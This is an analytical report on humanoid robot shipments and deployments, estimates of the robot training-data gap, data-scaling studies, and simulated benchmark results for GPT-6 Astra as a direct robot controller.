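| IDC | 2025 | over 85%, including guided tours | under 15% |
| Interact Analysis | 2025 | about 90% | about 10% |
| Counterpoint Research | first half of 2026 | over 60% | services 19%, manufacturing 13%, warehousing 5% |
| IDC | first half of 2026 | about 69% | about 31% |
| SAG | first half of 2026 | under 30% | over 70%, "industrial and commercial" |

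Based on Counterpoint's percentage breakdown, about 4,200 of the 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into services such as reception and shops, 2,900 into manufacturing and 1,100 into warehousing. Less than 3% of shipments, or under 700 robots, went to uses outside all of Counterpoint's categories, including private homes.

IDC's figures imply that shipments for uses other than shows, research, education and data collection rose about tenfold, from about 760 robots in the first half of 2025 to about 7,700 a year later. Shipments for those four uses grew about 4.4-fold over the same period.

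Revenue shares overstate how many humanoids do industrial work, because a full-size factory robot costs several times as much as a small one that dances. In 2025, entertainment brought in 26% of humanoid revenue, data production 22%, manufacturing 17%, services 15% and warehousing 6%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026). Manufacturing and warehousing together brought in 23% of revenue, while Interact Analysis put all real-world applications at only about 10% of production.

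### SAG's 70%

SAG's figure is doubtful evidence that factories have started buying humanoids in bulk, though TechRepublic presented it that way, because it leaves too little room for other uses. If industrial and commercial customers took over 70% of 19,100 robots, fewer than about 5,700 went to everyone else. Unitree alone shipped about 5,900 by SAG's count, and Counterpoint says Unitree's strongest market is research and education. If even half of Unitree's robots went to laboratories and schools, fewer than 2,800 would remain for every other maker's sales to researchers, teachers and show organisers. Counterpoint's shares imply that over 13,000 robots went to entertainment, research and data production.

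The most likely explanation is that SAG sorts robots mainly by who buys them. Companies that rent out dancing robots and companies that buy humanoids to record training data would both count as commercial customers. SAG's published summary does not define the category, so this is an inference.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 for industrial and professional service use, excluding consumer and military models (The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, 2026). The IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that many were not doing productive work, because the buyers were research institutions or companies generating data for AI models. The 7,000 sold equal about 1.3% of the 542,000 ordinary industrial robots that companies installed in 2024.

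Interact Analysis found that no one has yet deployed humanoids as a workforce at scale. This is compatible with SAG's 70%, since thousands of businesses could each buy a few robots to try out. According to Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026), Interact Analysis describes the roughly 10% in real-world use as mostly small proof-of-concept projects and says long-term installations with a clear business case are largely absent.

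### Chinese buyers and public money

Chinese customers bought about 78% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 by IDC's count and more than 85% by SAG's. China's government has made robots a priority. *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, describes national policies and funds that promote robotics, pay for research and support start-ups.

Public money reaches robot makers when state-owned companies buy humanoids, state programmes place them in public services, and local governments back training centres, sometimes called robot schools, where people guide robots through tasks to record data. Koetsier lists government data centres among the main destinations of 2026 shipments, and MERICS lists training centres among those of Chinese output in 2025. Leju Robotics has put its Kuavo humanoids in several training centres, according to Counterpoint.

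The size of demand from public buyers is uncertain because none of the research firms' published summaries lists a separate share for them. Marco Wang, an analyst at Interact Analysis, still considers state support the main reason Chinese makers and the Chinese market grew so fast in 2025. He attributes the leading makers' position to early research demand, attempts to gain media attention and trials out of curiosity, as Controls, Drives & Automation reported.

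Training centres could soon buy far fewer humanoids. They buy robots to produce data, and once a centre has enough robots it needs only replacements. Interact Analysis expects data collection to grow in the short term and then level off as simulation improves. Demand also depends on the expectation that humanoids will improve, since the centres are collecting data for robots that do not yet work well. If progress disappointed, local governments would have little reason to open more centres.

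### Theme parks, rentals and pharmacies

Services for the public produced most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026. One of the largest documented deployments is at Chimelong, a Chinese theme-park operator, where AgiBot's humanoids serve and guide visitors. Counterpoint expects about 1,000 of them there by the end of 2026, according to ITHome. That number equals roughly 7% of AgiBot's shipments in the first nine months of the year.

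Guiding visitors is easier than housework because a dull answer or a missed cue breaks nothing, and park staff are usually nearby. The account of the Chimelong deployment shows that a large customer wants the robots, but we can't tell from it how much help they need because it doesn't include working hours or the number of interventions.

Other robots go to rental companies. AgiBot's small X2 is popular in China's market for rented performers, according to Counterpoint, and Robotics & Automation News (2026) lists live performances, shops and promotional events as typical uses. Renting suits customers who want a humanoid for a day without having to maintain it. Rentals also make shipments harder to interpret. AgiBot has invested in the rental platform BOTSHARE, so if the platform buys AgiBot's robots, some of AgiBot's shipments go to a business it partly owns. If event organisers lose interest,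 rental companies will stop ordering long before their existing robots wear out.

Galbot's pharmacy project is better evidence of useful work. Galbot, a Beijing company that makes wheeled humanoids with two arms, runs the project with the delivery platform Meituan, and by the third quarter it had moved from a pilot to daily operation in shops. Counterpoint considers retail a demanding first market because products change quickly and shops operate around the clock, which exposes weaknesses that laboratory benchmarks miss. Galbot also uses data from real transactions to improve its software.

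A pharmacy is still easier for a robot than a kitchen, because most medicines come in rigid, labelled boxes and the operator can decide where each one goes. Counterpoint's account doesn't include the project's error rate or the number of remote interventions, so "daily operation" may involve a lot of human help. Galbot shipped over 1,100 humanoids for all uses in the first half of 2026, which is a rough ceiling on how many could have gone to pharmacies in that period.

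### Factories and warehouses

Industrial and logistics deployments are still mostly trials. Counterpoint expects them to grow more noticeably in the first half of 2027 among logistics companies, electronics makers and car suppliers. Carmakers were early adopters, but Bieller said they were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of robots per plant. Toyota has had seven humanoids from Agility Robotics at its plant in Woodstock, Ontario, since April, according to Világgazdaság's *400 ezer új kolléga érkezik a Toyotához, egyikük sem kér fizetést* (2026).

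These pilots are hard to reconcile with Counterpoint Research's *Auto Industry Represents Great Potential for Humanoid Robot Installations*, which forecast more than 1,000 humanoids in car plants worldwide through 2025. At 20 robots per plant, that would take more than 50 plants. The estimate may include robots that carmakers build and test themselves, or it may have been too high.

Three industrial cases have some detail, although most of it comes from the companies involved.

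- **CATL, fitting connectors.** The robot completely replaced manual work on this step, according to Kommersant's *IFR* (2026). At the 99% reliability that CATL claims, one connector in a hundred would still need attention, which a battery line can handle if it checks every pack.
- **Figure, sorting parcels.** Figure reported in 2026 that several of its humanoids had sorted parcels continuously for about 200 hours without operator intervention, also according to Kommersant.
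- **AgiBot, electronics and car parts.** Groups of its G2 robots load and unload machines and do assembly work on lines at Longcheer, an electronics maker, and Joyson, a car-parts supplier. Counterpoint says their contribution to productivity is rising steadily but gives no output figures.

Figure's run gives the most information about reliability. If interventions occur at random, 200 hours without one shows with 95% confidence that the group of robots needs fewer than one every 67 hours. At that rate, a household robot working two hours a day would need an intervention at most about once a month. The comparison is generous to Figure, because sorting parcels is much easier than doing laundry. A run without interventions can also include missorted parcels, and in a group, one robot can keep working while another is out of service.

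Speed is a bigger obstacle in factories. The founder of UBTECH has said that factory humanoids are "only half as efficient as humans", according to MERICS. At that pace, a robot would need 16 working hours to match a person's eight-hour shift, plus time to recharge. CATL's claim of human speed suggests a robot can do much better on a single, carefully prepared task. Half speed would be acceptable at home by the standard of Manifold's household question, which allows a robot five times the average human time.

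Companies say they intend to buy more. IDC found that over 80% of users plan to use humanoids for tasks such as stacking pallets, picking and loading machines within three years. Announcing a plan doesn't commit a company to buying, and press reports can exaggerate what was announced. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reported that Toyota would deploy 400,000 humanoids. Toyota's technology chief, Hiroki Nakajima, had described a plan for robots of all kinds, starting in 2028, with 150,000 for group companies and 250,000 for suppliers. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reported that most would be conventional industrial machines and that Toyota has not approved a budget. The 400,000 therefore can't be counted as demand for humanoids.

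### From workplaces to unfamiliar homes

Deployments can show that customers want humanoids, especially when the same customer orders more. Booster Robotics, which sells cheap programmable humanoids to developers, schools and robot competitions, gets repeat orders from institutions, so at least some buyers found the first robots worth the money. Long deployments can also show how durable the hardware is, because a few months of shifts in a shop wear out grippers and cables as a demonstration does not. This is directly relevant to the argument among Manifold's traders about unreliable hardware.

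Deployments are much weaker evidence that a robot could work alone in a home it has not seen before. Shipment counts don't distinguish remotely steered robots from autonomous ones. Hours worked in one factory come from a building that engineers can rearrange to suit the robot, and most families won't do that to their homes.

As Galbot opens more pharmacies, they could provide better evidence of whether its robots cope with unfamiliar places, because each shop is a new building. The useful measure would be how often a person had to step in during the first days at each new shop, before Galbot had collected any data there. If that number fell towards zero from one shop to the next, it would be evidence that the robots can cope, at least when handling boxes.

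## Estimates of how much training data robots need

Galbot and Tesla are both short of training data. Galbot learns from the sales its robots make in pharmacies, and Tesla plans to have Optimus robots practise in a dedicated building. Language model developers can collect text from the internet, but robot developers need recordings that pair camera images with the exact movements of a hand or gripper, and they have to make most of these themselves.

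### Goldberg's 100,000 years

In the Science Robotics editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Ken Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings. He wrote that, at current collection rates, a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset would be available in 100,000 years.

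Goldberg doesn't state a word count or a reading speed, but ordinary values reproduce his result. Someone reading nonstop at 250 words a minute gets through about 131 million words a year (250 × 60 × 8,760), or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. According to the Ars Technica article *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, language models process "trillions of words" in training, which is consistent with this figure. The comparison is therefore between 876 million hours for language and 8,760 hours for robots.

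Larger datasets appeared within months. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist reported 270,000 hours in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. By April 2026 the company had more than 500,000 hours, or about 57 years. People recorded these hours with wearable devices, so Goldberg might not count them as robot data. The table shows how much the gap changes if they do count, and if robots need more or less experience than language models.

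| Assumptions | Years of data needed | Years available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's figures | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000-fold |
| Reader twice as fast | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000-fold |
| Generalist's data counts | 100,000 | 57 | 1,750-fold |
| Generalist's data counts, and robots need a hundredth as much as language models | 1,000 | 57 | 18-fold |
| Generalist's data counts, and robots need ten times as much | 1,000,000 | 57 | 17,500-fold |

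Nobody knows which of the last three rows is closest to the amount robots need. Goldberg expects robots to need much more data than language models because the problem is more complex, as he said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

An hour of reading is also hard to compare with an hour of handling objects. A reader takes in about four words a second. Recording the position, orientation and opening of two grippers 100 times a second produces about 1,400 numbers a second. Counting words and numbers instead of hours would shrink Goldberg's original gap to about 300-fold, but successive measurements are so similar that the count overstates how much a robot can learn from them.

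The growth of data collection matters more than the reading speed. In November 2025 Generalist was adding over 10,000 hours a week, or about 59 years of data every year. At that pace it would need about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's total of 100,000 years. If its stock of data doubled every year from April 2026, it would need about 11 years, and with doubling every six months it would reach the total in the second half of 2031. In a UC Berkeley News interview published by The Robot Report, Goldberg said that humanoids able to work as surgeons or butlers won't arrive in two, five or even ten years, which is roughly what yearly doubling implies. The 100,000-year total holds only if collection never speeds up, and Goldberg uses it to argue for better ways of collecting data, not as a forecast.

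### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks thinks humanoid companies are collecting the wrong kind of data, so collecting more of it won't help. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that in the three great successes of learning from raw data (speech recognition, image labelling and language models), engineers first prepared the data in a form suited to human senses or language. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, a technique from telephone engineering. Image networks preserve which pixels are neighbours, and language models break text into parts of words. People had long known how to store and transmit speech, pictures and writing, but no one has developed a comparable way to record what a hand feels and play it back.

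Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Figure and Tesla have said they will train their humanoids on video of people doing chores, which does not record what those people feel with their hands.

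He also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most learn a policy that maps current sensor readings directly to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch.

In replies to readers, Brooks says that he isn't arguing about speed, and that an all-vision approach with ordinary cameras "will not get there". His premise is therefore that a robot trained only on video can't learn the full range of human hand tasks, however much video it gets. A robot that learned from video alone to strike matches, button shirts and find things in an unfamiliar kitchen drawer would be strong evidence against him.

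The match video supports a weaker claim than this. The woman did light the match, and taking four times as long would be within the fivefold time limit of Manifold's household question. But she had learned the task with normal touch, and she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm. One reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that Stenger's dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing demands.

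Another reader pointed out that sceptics once said language models could never master language without experiencing the things it describes. This is the best objection, because those models did master language. Whether the same is true of robots depends on how much information about touch is visible. A camera can record a sponge bending under pressure, but it usually can't record a wet glass starting to slip.

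Recording touch is possible in principle. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT attached a robot hand to a glove, about 10 cm from the wearer's hand, so that the robot hand's touch sensors record contact while the person does the task. Brooks calls this a step beyond visual data but far short of what a human hand senses.

### What the scaling experiments found

Several groups have measured how performance changes as training data grows. Most hold back some recordings, have the model predict the next movements in them, and measure the average error. This test is much cheaper than running robots.

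*EgoScale* (2026), NVIDIA's study of first-person human video, trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video and found that error fell linearly with the logarithm of the hours (R² = 0.9983). The relation is L = a − b ln D, where L is the error, D is the hours of data, and a and b are constants, so each doubling of the data removes the same amount of error. Models with lower error also tended to handle objects better on real robots. *Motus2* (2026) found the same relation with two-camera video at four dataset sizes between 2,000 and 20,000 hours. The relation can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually predict an error below zero.

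Generalist instead fitted a power law, L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where D_c and α are constants for a given task. Under this law, each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. The published formula doesn't give the value of α, which determines how much more data is needed to reduce the error. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data if α is 0.25 and about 1,000 times as much if α is 0.1.

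*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) trained versions of a model on different amounts of data and tested them on unfamiliar tasks without any practice. Success rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of data to 22.6% with 1,200, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000, and showed no sign of levelling off. Each doubling between the last two sizes added about 6.5 percentage points. If that continued, 95% success would take almost 7 million hours, or about 800 years of recordings. The average gain over the whole range was about 4 points per doubling, which implies roughly 20,000 years of recordings. Both extrapolations are crude, because success usually rises more slowly near 100% and the versions did not use equal amounts of computing. Both are still well below Goldberg's 100,000 years, but far above what any company has collected.

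Robots need much less data for a task if they can practise it. Generalist trained its GEN-1 model on its recordings from wearable devices, without any robot data, and then on about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
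| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 can't all be due to data, because Generalist also changed the algorithms and let the newer model learn from its own attempts. The company says other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. The tasks are also closer to factory work than to housework, where an hour of practice for every new object and room would add up quickly.

By August 2026 Generalist had further reduced the practice its robots needed. In *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, its newest model succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% of the time after ten small training updates on five minutes of data. The ten tasks were short and simple, such as stacking two cups, folding paper and opening a book cover, according to IoT Tech News.

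These results come from a company's tests of its own product, and academic results with a different model are much lower. In *VICTR* (2026), Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, on their own recordings and tested it on eight unfamiliar tasks with a real robot. It succeeded 6.2% of the time, or 23.8% when it was also given the relevant moment from one of ten demonstrations. The paper also reports these rates as 2.7% and 25.0%, but most attempts failed either way.

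More data doesn't always help. Generalist found that models with 1 billion parameters (adjustable values) stopped improving early, while models with 6 or 7 billion kept learning. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) warns that pooling recordings from different robots may bring no gain unless their movements are in a common format, because the model otherwise wastes capacity reconciling them. In *Scaling Dexterous Manipulation via Action Representation Pretraining* (2026), success on a set of hand tasks rose from 40.9% to 57.8% as human data grew from 10 to 500 hours, but data beyond that did not reliably help. The study suggests that the variety of movements may matter as much as the hours.

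Most of this research measures whether robots can cope with new objects and tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that precision and reliability are a separate problem, and that it is still unknown how they improve with data. Manifold's 5% failure limit concerns reliability, so the curves above may be of little use for predicting when a robot will meet it.

### Simulation, human video, fleets and general models

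Simulation can produce unlimited data, and it works well for teaching robots to walk. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy on about 1,000 simulated walking bodies, and it controlled real robots without further training. Contact between hands and objects is harder to simulate, and Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Simulation may still be useful for showing a robot what to do. Generalist gave GEN-1.5 a demonstration from a simulator, and a real robot then did the task, even though the model had never trained on simulated data.

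Human video is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, a third of his target. He doubts it will be much use, because software can't accurately recover the three-dimensional movements of fingers from flat images. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) supports his doubt but also shows a way around the problem. Researchers trained one set of models on human video with labels for hand motion. On three real-robot tasks, success rose from 55% without video to 75% with 3,000 hours, then fell to 55% with 5,000 hours. A second set learned from "latent actions", compressed codes for whatever changes between one video frame and the next, and reached 85% with 5,000 hours. Each figure comes from 60 trials and could be off by about 10 points, but the 30-point difference at 5,000 hours is very unlikely to be chance.

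It remains unsettled how much human data is worth relative to robot data. In *UniWAM* (2026), adding human video helped only once the datasets reached about 1,000 hours. By contrast, *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that an earlier study, HumanScale, found that human data can outperform the same number of hours of robot data. It also reports that another project, Dyna-2, trained on one million hours of human video, about 114 years, and that its robots performed better as the data grew. These results don't answer Brooks's objection, because the video contains no touch data.

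Goldberg would collect the data by putting robots to work and recording what they do, as the robot-taxi company Waymo does. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. Its robots drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Goldberg puts the largest robot dataset at one year, presumably leaving out Ambi's data because package sorting is too narrow to train a general robot. To make robots like Ambi's reliable enough to sell before they have much data, he would combine learning with conventional engineering, such as motion planning based on geometry.

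A large fleet could close the gap quickly. The roughly 4,000 humanoids that went into manufacturing and warehousing in the first half of 2026 would produce about 900 years of data a year if each worked and recorded 2,000 hours annually. At the same rate, the 750,000 humanoids that IDC expects companies to ship in 2030 would record 100,000 years of data in about seven months. But most humanoids go to shows, schools and laboratories, and a robot that repeats one task all day adds little variety. A fleet working in many different homes would supply the varied data needed, but families will buy such robots in large numbers only once they are useful.

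General models reduce the need for robot data by bringing knowledge from text and images. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), enlarging the general model underlying a robot policy from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters raised success on one simulated benchmark from 39.4% to 77.4%, with only five demonstrations per task. The advantage generally shrank as the number of demonstrations grew, which suggests that a large model partly substitutes for robot data. GPT-6 Astra, a language model used to control robots directly, outscored trained policies on a simulated benchmark without any robot-specific training. A robot run by such a model already benefits from the 100,000 years of text and images that Goldberg's calculation treats as something robots still have to match. It still lacks the experience of force and slipping that text doesn't supply.

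### Forecasts that depend on the data gap

Goldberg's estimate of more than ten years depends almost entirely on the data gap, so it would shorten if data collection kept doubling every few months or if general models made most of the data unnecessary. Sergey Levine's median estimate of 2030 for a robot that runs a household assumes that working robots will collect the missing data, so it would move later if companies deployed too few of them. The Metaculus forecasters who cited the need for teleoperated training data as a reason for doubt should become more optimistic if one demonstration is enough for most chores.

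Another million hours of video shouldn't change Brooks's forecast, but a cheap way to record touch would, and so would a robot that became dexterous without touch data. Even then, he expects it to take years to get from research to solid laboratory demonstrations, and years more to reach products that are useful to customers. Scientific American reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the whole matter "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025.

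Some reasons to expect a long wait are hardware problems that closing the data gap would not fix. The Manifold trader blamed worn grippers and damaged cables, and Musk postponed Optimus partly because of problems with the durability of its hands.

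## Benchmark results in simulation

Most of the evidence on language models controlling robots directly comes from simulators, where a model can make thousands of attempts without breaking anything. Nearly all the studies of GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller are preprints from the two months after its release in September 2026. Few other groups have had time to repeat the experiments, and the studies tested the model under very different rules.

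### How RoboDojo scores a robot

RoboDojo, a benchmark published in July 2026, appears in most of these studies. It consists of 42 tabletop tasks, from stacking bowls to playing tic-tac-toe, performed by two simulated arms with grippers. A controller attempts each task 50 times, for a total of 2,100 attempts.

The simulator scores each attempt, regardless of what the model reports about its own progress. The success rate is the share of attempts that complete the whole task. A second measure, the Score, gives partial credit for finishing some stages. In one attempt at filling an egg holder, the robot moved all four eggs into the holder and the model reported that they were seated, but the simulator gave only partial credit. Other tasks give no partial credit. For example, a robot asked to pick up a named object earns 100 points for lifting it at least 10 cm and none for anything less.

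RoboDojo divides its tasks into five groups and gives each group equal weight in the overall score, so an attempt at one of the six memory tasks counts twice as much as an attempt at one of the 12 generalisation tasks. The table gives success rates for GPT-6 Astra, DM0.5 (the highest-scoring trained policy on the benchmark's public leaderboard) and GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Group | Tasks | Example | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
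|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 12 | Stacking bowls in altered scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Precision | 8 | Inserting tubes into a rack | 4.0% | 16.8% | 0% |
| Long sequences | 8 | Putting bottles in a bin | 8.3% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Memory | 6 | Imitating a sorting sequence | 38.7% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| Open-ended | 8 | Picking up a named object | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| **Average** | 42 | | **22.5%** | **19.3%** | **0.9%** |

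### Astra against 40 trained policies

These figures come from Zhang and colleagues, some of whom belong to the RoboDojo team. In their control loop, the model names a target position, software moves the arm and new images come back. The model could make at most 100 decisions per attempt. The simulator also had its own step limit, and arm movements used up steps in proportion to their distance. The model received colour images without depth measurements, so it had to estimate distances from the pictures. It kept a text record of all its earlier moves, but only the two latest sets of images.

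The model also received a written recipe for each task from RoboDojo's public wiki. The recipe describes the task and how the simulator awards points, but gives no sequence of movements. The 40 trained policies were scored by the same simulator but did not get this text, because Zhang and colleagues copied the policies' results from the leaderboard on 10 September instead of rerunning them. The policies had a different advantage, since developers normally train them on the benchmark's demonstrations, and Astra saw none.

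Astra's average success rate was 22.48%, compared with 19.34% for DM0.5 and 0.88% for GPT-5.5. Astra leads DM0.5 only because of the open-ended group. Averaged over the other four groups, DM0.5 succeeded 23.7% of the time and Astra 20.4%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study of the model on 12 benchmarks, points out that the benchmark has no demonstrations of the open-ended tasks, which is probably why no trained policy reached 5% on them. A household robot often gets requests that nobody has demonstrated to it, so this group deserves more weight for homes than its one-fifth share. The precision group matters at least as much, and Astra succeeded only 4% of the time on it.

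Several RoboDojo tasks resemble housework. For each one, the next table gives the Scores of Astra and of the best of the four leading trained policies on that task. Scores include partial credit.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best of four trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a named object | 84.0 | 28.0 |
| Folding clothes | 76.4 | 57.5 |
| Stacking bowls | 66.5 | 56.4 |
| Organising a table | 39.5 | 62.5 |
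| Putting bottles in a bin | 35.3 | 97.7 |
| Pouring liquid into a cup | 4.0 | 42.0 |
| Hanging mugs | 0.9 | 16.3 |
| Making toast | 0.5 | 12.7 |

Only the bottle task reaches the level that Manifold's household question requires, and only with a trained policy. A system that always picked the better controller for each task would average about 57 points across the eight tasks.

Many of Astra's failures came from movement rather than understanding. In a mahjong task, it chose the tile that matched the opponent's play but never completed the task in 50 attempts, while the best trained policy succeeded 90% of the time. When building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. The harness may be partly responsible, because a loop of separate position targets can't easily express continuous contact or a quick catch. Depth measurements might also help. *Large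 Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that Astra could use depth readings when it had them and could correct its actions from touch signals. This is relevant to Rodney Brooks's argument about touch, although correcting a grip from a touch signal falls far short of the dexterity of a human hand.

### Demonstrations and disturbances

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Astra does better when given an example of the task. They repeated 340 attempts from the main experiment, adding one example of the same task in a different layout. Success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and arm positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written description. Most of the loss came on tasks that Astra could already do sometimes. The model may have copied positions from the example that did not fit the new scene, but the experiment doesn't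 rule out other causes, such as the length of the prompt.

In another test, the researchers interfered with the robot without telling the model. They used eight layouts in which Astra could normally pick up the named object.

| Interference | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Images upside down | 8 |
| Images mirrored left to right | 6 |
| Random shift of about 10 cm on every move | 3 |
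| Reversed coordinate axes | 4 |
| Only one wrist camera working | 3 |

In one attempt with reversed axes, the model wrote that it had mixed up forward and back, then lifted the scissors. A home robot will need this kind of correction when a camera gets knocked or an arm drifts out of calibration. But eight attempts per condition are too few to rank the disturbances, and nobody ran a trained policy under the same conditions for comparison.

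They also planned to run RoboDojo's physical version, but stopped after the model repeatedly issued unsafe or physically unreasonable commands. Some of these commands damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Of the 33 attempts they kept, only one, at stacking bowls, succeeded completely. Because testing was cut short and only selected attempts were kept, the results can't give a success rate for physical robots. They do show that checking in software whether a target is reachable does not make the movement safe.

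### Why the same model scores from 16% to 82%

Astra's published success rates on RoboDojo differ about fivefold. The next table lists each rate and what the model was given in that case.

| Study | Set-up | Success |
|---|---|---|
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | One movement per decision | 15.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written recipe, all 42 tasks | 22.5% |
| *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* | Ten selected tasks | 26.0% |
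| Zhou and colleagues | Tools for looking up earlier observations | 26.9% |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | Demonstrations studied beforehand | 29.7% |
| *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* | Ten selected tasks, with a trained policy's proposals | 48.0% |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | Demonstrations and a trained policy's proposals | 54.2% |
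| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | Demonstrations and up to ten times the steps | 81.9% |

The form of the commands accounts for some of the spread. In the 12-benchmark study, success was 9.7% when the model set joint angles, 15.6% when it gave target positions for the gripper and 18.1% when it gave a direction and a distance. Letting the model choose how many movements to make before looking again raised success to 20% and cut token use by more than half. Forcing it to make four at a time lowered success to 11.4%. Wang and colleagues had already shown with JustRUA that changing the harness alone can make a large difference.

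Adding a trained policy helped only when the language model supervised it. When Astra set subgoals and π0.5 carried them out unchecked, the success rate was 5.8%, slightly below the 6.9% that π0.5 achieved alone. When Astra reviewed each proposed movement and could change or reject it, success rose to 23.6%. Reviewing four movements at a time raised it to 25.8% and used about a third as many tokens. The best combination reached 54.2% but used nearly seven times as many tokens as reviewing four movements at a time.

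The finding that one example makes Astra worse does not contradict the results of preparing from demonstrations, because the two procedures are very different. In the 12-benchmark study, the model went through each task's training demonstrations before testing. It wrote a package of notes, reference movements, short Python programs, completion checks and recovery procedures, which the researchers then froze. During the test, the programs retrieved a suitable reference movement and the model adapted it to the scene. The package depends on demonstrations that resemble the test. RoboDojo's open-ended tasks have no demonstrations, so the model had to use packages built from the other task groups, and its success was the lowest of the five groups.

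The extra steps made the most difference. Success on RoboDojo roughly tripled when the model could take up to ten times the official number of steps, and about three-quarters of its previously unfinished attempts then succeeded. Together, these figures imply a success rate of about 28% under the official limit. The gains came from letting the model detect a missed grasp, change its approach and try again, which the strict limit had been cutting short.

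The 81.9% is therefore not comparable with DM0.5's 19.3%, which comes from the official limit. It does show that most failures under that limit were recoverable, but the remaining failures often weren't. In one attempt, a cup tipped over and its liquid spilled. The model righted the cup and went on pouring, but it couldn't undo the spill. In another, the robot had stored a laptop and hung up a pair of headphones, then went back to adjust an earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand. Under the Manifold criteria, a person would have to fix both.

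*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends comparing models on the same harness, and harnesses on the same model, with the same tasks and budgets. Few pairs of rows in the table meet these conditions.

### Hands, mobile robots and humanoids

The robot maker Galbot, which runs the pharmacy project, tested Astra on a wider range of robot bodies in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. For four kinds of manipulation, its researchers compared Astra acting alone, a trained policy acting alone, and Astra reviewing the policy's proposals.

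| Simulated task set | Astra alone | Trained policy alone | Astra with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms with grippers, ten RoboDojo tasks | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| One arm with a gripper, ten RoboLab tasks | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| Five-fingered hands, ten tasks (score out of 100) | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |
| Arm on a mobile base, 15 RoboCasa tasks | 33% | 23% | 39% |

Astra alone falls furthest behind a trained policy when controlling hands. It often closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away, or lifted the object with two fingers and lost it. When the policy supplied the movements, Astra changed only about 12% of the steps, yet the combined score was 17 points higher than the policy's own. Most of Astra's corrections dealt with missed grasps, dropped objects and bad placements.

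Turning an object within the hand was harder still. Galbot's researchers gave Astra a cylinder that the hand already held securely and asked it to keep the cylinder rotating at a set speed. A controller trained only for this task kept the cylinder at the target angle 77% of the time, while Astra did so 0.5% of the time. With a rectangular block, Astra never dropped it but turned it too slowly. To keep an object turning, some fingers have to let go and move while the others hold on, but Astra mostly kept its grip. People make these finger movements when they unscrew a jar or turn a key in their fingers, so the result is evidence against a dexterous humanoid under direct control.

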